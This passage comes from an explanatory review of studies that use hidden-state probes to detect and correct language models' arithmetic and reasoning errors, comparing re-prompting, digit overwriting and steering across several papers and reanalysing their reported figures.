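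These results don't imply that an arithmetic error detector would fail in long solutions, because detecting a wrong sum is a different task from finding the step where a solution fails. A sum is right or wrong whatever the model writes next, and the detector reads a known token. Which step counts as the failing one depends on what the model would write next. That step may contain no false statement but start a method that this model can't complete. A step with a wrong sum is not the failing step if the model usually recovers from it.

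The labels for failing steps are also noisy because each depends on a small number of continuations. The researchers think this noise is the main reason for the poor results. But averaging five of the 4B probes beat the length rule by 2.6 points under one of two training settings, so the hidden states probably contain a little information about where a solution failed.

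## Can the probes' warnings be used to correct the errors?

Sun and colleagues used an error detector to decide when Gemma 2 should redo a sum. The detector was the single network they had trained on isolated sums. They applied it at layer 25 to the 685 word-problem steps and had the model recompute every step it flagged. The best version of this method fixed 21 of the 178 flagged steps that were wrong (11.8%).

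The researchers prompt the model to redo each flagged step by adding text after it. They add a short message such as "That step looks suspicious. Let's re-do just this step:" and repeat the equation up to the equals sign, for example "123+456=". The model continues from there, with the wrong result still in the text above. The detector also flagged 22 correct steps, and the researchers counted how many of those stayed correct.

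| Message | Wrong steps fixed, of 178 | Right steps kept, of 22 |
|---|---|---|
| The step "looks suspicious" | 21 (11.8%) | 22 |
| The step "looks incorrect" | 21 (11.8%) | 22 |
| The calculation "is incorrect" | 18 (10.1%) | 22 |
| The step is "definitely wrong" | 16 (9.0%) | 21 |
| An admission of error, then an instruction to add "step by step" | 11 (6.2%) | 22 |

The last message probably did worst because it asks the model to add step by step, which the format doesn't allow. The equation up to "=" comes right after the message, so the model has to give the result immediately.

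### What the 11.8% means

The paper's introduction describes this as correcting up to 11% of the wrong steps, but that is a share of only the 178 wrong steps that the detector caught. If half of the 685 steps were wrong, there were about 342 errors, of which the detector caught about 52% and re-prompting fixed about 6%. Both percentages are estimates because the set was only roughly balanced, and they would be higher if fewer than half the steps were wrong.

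On the same assumption, the detector was right on about 73% of the steps, below the 85% that Sun and colleagues report for detectors trained on isolated sums and then used on word problems. Part of the gap may come from the fact that the researchers trained the detector on the hundreds digit alone, but in this experiment counted a step as correct only if the whole number was correct.

Both rates also describe single steps. Sun and colleagues don't report how many word problems ended with the right answer after the corrections.

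None of the 22 correct steps became wrong after re-prompting, but that is too small a sample to show that re-prompting is safe. Even if it made one correct step in eight wrong, all 22 would stay correct about 5% of the time.

There is also no run in which the model redoes every step, so it's hard to say what the detector contributes. If redoing a right step never did any harm, the model could simply redo everything, which would also give it a chance to fix the errors the detector missed. The detector would then only save computation. It improves accuracy over redoing everything only if redoing right steps sometimes makes them wrong, and the experiment is too small to measure how often that happens.

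### False alarms at natural error rates

How far false alarms would outnumber real errors in normal use depends on how often the model is wrong. Suppose a detector has the same accuracy *a* on right and wrong answers, and a fraction *e* of all answers are wrong. The share of its flags that point to real errors is

*ae* / (*ae* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *e*)).

If the detector is 95% accurate on isolated sums and Gemma 2 gets 1.04% of them wrong, then in 10,000 sums the detector flags about 99 of the 104 wrong answers and about 495 of the 9,896 right ones. Only about 17% of its flags are real errors.

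The share of flags that mark real errors is a little higher on word problems because the model makes more mistakes in them. About 5.9% of its well-formed steps are wrong, so about 26% of the flags from a detector with 85% accuracy would mark real errors. If the detector instead flags 6% of right steps and 52% of wrong ones, as estimated above, the share is about a third.

Out of 1,000 well-formed steps, the 85% detector would flag about 50 wrong ones and 141 right ones. Fixing 11.8% of the flagged wrong steps would repair about six. Spoiling 4.2% of the flagged right steps would cancel that gain, and the "definitely wrong" message spoiled one right step in 22, or 4.5%. So we can't tell from the published numbers whether re-prompting would raise or lower Gemma 2's accuracy in normal use.

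A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms, at the cost of missing more errors. Sun and colleagues don't report how that trade-off looks.

### Re-prompting on longer sums

Wen and colleagues tried re-prompting on sums of three long numbers, and accuracy fell in all three models they tested. In their version, a probe predicts each correct digit as the model writes the answer. If the model writes a different digit, the program inserts the "looks incorrect" message, repeats the sum with the answer so far, and has the model try that digit again.

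| Model and length of numbers | Digits right before | Digits right after | Wrong digits fixed | Right digits kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, 10 digits | 86.26% | 79.90% | 0.08% | 99.98% |
| Gemma-3-4B, 10 digits | 72.86% | 71.41% | 17.57% | 91.33% |
| Qwen3-8B, 12 digits | 93.29% | 88.06% | 8.43% | 93.79% |

The first row, for Qwen3-4B, is inconsistent. If the model kept 99.98% of its right digits, its accuracy could hardly have fallen by six points. The new accuracy should roughly equal the old accuracy times the share of right digits kept, plus the old error rate times the share of wrong digits fixed. This formula gives 71.3% for Gemma-3-4B and 88.1% for Qwen3-8B, almost exactly the reported values. For Qwen3-4B it gives 86.3%, but the reported value is 79.9%.

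The appendix doesn't resolve this, and its report that re-prompting changed 10.4% of Qwen3-4B's output makes the 99.98% look even less plausible. For accuracy to drop to 79.9%, the model would have to keep about 92.6% of its correct digits, close to the figures for the other two models. The 99.98% is most likely a mistake or a measure of something else, and the 0.08% may have the same problem. The drop in accuracy fits the other results.

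Wen and colleagues attribute the fall partly to the wrong digit staying in the model's key-value cache (its stored record of earlier tokens), where it continues to influence the model even after the message has flagged it as wrong. They also suggest that a weak verbal hint can't correct errors the model makes with high confidence, but they don't test either explanation.

Their other results suggest that the messages themselves cause errors. When they replaced Qwen3-8B's digits with a probe's predictions, only 1.1% of the correct digits became wrong, so the probe must have disagreed with about that many. When they re-prompted the model using a probe of the same design, 6.2% became wrong. Most of the additional errors probably came from messages left in the text, which could disturb later digits or set off more false alarms.

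This experiment interrupts the model after a single digit of a number, which is more disruptive than having it redo a whole equation as in the original experiment, and the sums are much harder. Still, it shows that re-prompting can turn many right answers wrong, which the 22 cases couldn't rule out.

### Overwriting the digit

Replacing the digit directly worked better. On Qwen3-4B, a probe trained to predict the correct digit fixed 31.7% of the wrong digits and kept 97.7% of the right ones, raising accuracy from 86.26% to 89.13%.

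Wen and colleagues' own method uses two probes. One reads the last digit of the column's total before the carry is added, and the other estimates the carry as a continuous number, which is rounded down to get the actual carry. The program checks whether the model's digit fits both readings. Suppose the column's total ends in 7 and the carry estimate is 0.95. With a tolerance of 0.1, the true value could lie between 0.85 and 1.05, so the carry could be 0 or 1, and the program accepts either a 7 or an 8. If the estimate is 0.80, only a carry of 0 is plausible, and the program changes an 8 to a 7.

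With that tolerance, the method fixed 30.5% of the wrong digits, kept 98.1% of the right ones and reached 89.56% accuracy. The share of completely correct answers rose from 28.1% to 32.4%. With no tolerance, the method fixed 44.4% of the wrong digits but made so many right ones wrong that the share of completely correct answers fell to 23.2%. The two-probe method has no consistent advantage over plain replacement. On Qwen3-8B, replacement raised that share from 56.3% to 64.4%, while the two-probe method, with the same tolerance of 0.1, raised it to 57.1%.

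To find the weak point, the researchers gave the program the true value of one quantity at a time, with the tolerance set to zero.

| Column total | Carry | Digits right | Wrong digits fixed | Right digits kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From probe | From probe | 86.7% | 42.3% | 93.9% |
| From probe | True value | 96.0% | 69.3% | 99.0% |
| True value | From probe | 90.5% | 65.4% | 94.6% |

Supplying the true carry helps far more than supplying the true column total, so the carry is the bottleneck, as the paper's account of addition errors predicts. The two substitutions fix similar shares of wrong digits and differ mainly because an imprecise carry leads the program to change digits that were already right.

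Overwriting isn't self-correction in the usual sense, because the probe, rather than the model, supplies the digit. This means the model doesn't have to repeat a calculation it has just got wrong. *Legible Failures* (2026) reports a similar pattern on a different task, recalling which items in a prompt belong together. Pushing the hidden state towards the probe's reading raised accuracy in all eight models, by 17 points on average, but preserved between 64% and 97% of the answers that were already right.

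### Correcting long solutions

On longer problems, even a perfect detector might not help much. Yuan and colleagues tested a probe on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style mathematics problems. The probe detected wrong solutions very well in Qwen2.5-3B but less well in the 7B version, where its AUROC was 0.737. They then tried to use it in four ways.

Retrying is the method closest to re-prompting. Asking the models to review and correct every solution lowered accuracy by three points, from 60% to 57% for the 3B model and from 70% to 67% for the 7B. Retrying only the wrong solutions, which requires knowing the answers, raised accuracy by one point, so the 3B model fixed about one in 40 of its wrong solutions and the 7B about one in 30. The difference between the two results implies that reviewing every solution also made 6 or 7% of the right ones wrong.

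They also generated up to 12 solutions per problem and kept the one with the lowest error score. With 12 solutions, the 3B model reached 62% accuracy, compared with 56% for picking a solution at random and 75% for picking the most common answer. At least one of the 12 solutions was right for 88% of the problems, so better selection could have raised accuracy much further. A probe that mostly recognizes hard problems would do badly here, because it has to choose between solutions to the same problem.

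To steer the model, they subtracted the probe's "error direction" from its hidden states as it wrote. Accuracy rose by at most four points, and the strongest setting lowered the 3B model's accuracy by six points. Finally, they copied hidden states from correct solutions into new attempts at the same problems. Fully replacing the original states cut the 3B model's accuracy from 65% to 35%, and blending the original and copied states equally cut it to zero.

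Unlike the other results in that last experiment, subtracting the error direction raised the 7B model's accuracy from 33% to 47%. But the published percentages all fit a set of 15 problems, so the gain may be only two more correct answers.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that the error signal is "diagnostic, not causal". The retry results support only the narrower claim that these models rarely correct a wrong solution when asked. The copying experiment is weaker evidence about the signal, because replacing a whole hidden state changes all the information the state encodes, not just whether the model has made an error.

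Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, planted wrong results in the early steps of arithmetic problems. Their probes detected the planted errors almost perfectly, with AUROCs above 0.98, but did no better than chance at predicting whether those errors would make the final answer wrong. The abstract reports that re-prompting broke about as many right answers as it fixed wrong ones, while the results section reports that it did neither, so there was no clear gain in either account. Sampling several continuations and keeping the one with the lowest error score did better on Llama 3.1 8B. It broke no right answers, but fixed only four wrong ones.

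### Are right answers hidden in failed reasoning?

The title of *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas, April 2026) seems to suggest the opposite. The researchers recovered the right answer to over 99% of GSM8K questions, including nearly all of those the model had got wrong when reasoning step by step.

They ran each question twice, once with written reasoning and once with an instruction to give only the answer. They then copied the hidden state of a single token from the first run into the end of the prompt in the second, and let the model continue. They repeated this for every token of the reasoning and about half the layers, which comes to about 2,400 attempts for a 150-token solution in the 32-layer Llama 3.1 8B. A question counted as recoverable if any attempt gave the right answer.

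When the written reasoning had failed, a median of only 8.1% of the attempts succeeded, and identifying the successful ones required knowing the right answer. Some successes also had little to do with the copied content. When Mehrafarin and colleagues replaced successful states with random vectors of the same length, 20.7% still led to the right answer.

Many of the successes seem to come from the model attempting the problem afresh. It was right 62.5% of the time when it went on to write out full reasoning and 10.8% of the time when it gave only a final answer. A usable method would have to choose where to copy from without knowing the answer. The best single choice of position and layer recovered about 80% of the questions, fewer than the 84.6% that Llama 3.1 8B got right by ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

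The paper's results are consistent with those of Yuan and colleagues. Both found that when a model makes many attempts, at least one is usually right, and neither found a good way to pick out the right one using hidden states.

### Why models miss their own errors

If a late hidden state contains information about the correct digit, it seems odd that the model doesn't use it to detect the mistake. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation based on the order of the layers. They gave four small models short word problems with worked solutions and had them judge whether each solution was valid. Every problem required adding two single-digit numbers, which all four models could do perfectly.

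The models often detected a mismatch between a solution's calculation and its final answer, such as 5 + 8 = 16 followed by the conclusion that Jane has 13 apples. They did much worse when the same wrong number appeared in both. Qwen2.5-1.5B was right on only 12% of those solutions.

The researchers traced the judgment to a few attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between tokens. These heads, in the lower and middle layers, compare the digits of the two numbers and respond when the digits match. A probe could read the correct sum only in higher layers, after this comparison. Later tokens can't easily make up for this, because their middle layers have no direct access to the higher layers of earlier tokens.

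To test the explanation, Bertolazzi and colleagues took the hidden state from layer 22 at the first digit of the result and added it to the hidden state in layer 1 at the next digit. This improved Qwen2.5-1.5B's detection of the repeated errors by about 81%, presumably in percentage points, and the trend was similar in the other models. This is fairly strong evidence that the models had missed these errors because they lacked that information, at least for tiny sums in small models.

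The explanation fits Sun and colleagues' results, since their detector reads layer 25 of 26, where the information is available. But it only explains why a model fails to notice an error, not why the model fails to fix one after a message has pointed it out. A simpler explanation is probably enough for that second failure: the model repeats the calculation with the same uncertain carry, and its old answer is still in its context.

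Second attempts help in some settings. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 27B check its answers to 7,227 trivia questions and then answer again, and its accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%. They also trained a probe to predict, among the wrong answers the model changed, which would become right. The probe's AUROC was only 0.614, but the model's stated confidence and token probabilities did no better than chance. A more accurate probe of this kind would be more useful for re-prompting than an error detector, because it would identify the errors that a second attempt can fix.

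Models trained for long reasoning may also need less outside help. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), Qwen3-4B explicitly corrected errors planted in its reasoning in 42.7% of GSM8K cases and 81.9% of MATH-500 cases, without a probe's warning. But planted errors are probably easier for a model to fix than its own, because it may be able to do the calculation correctly.
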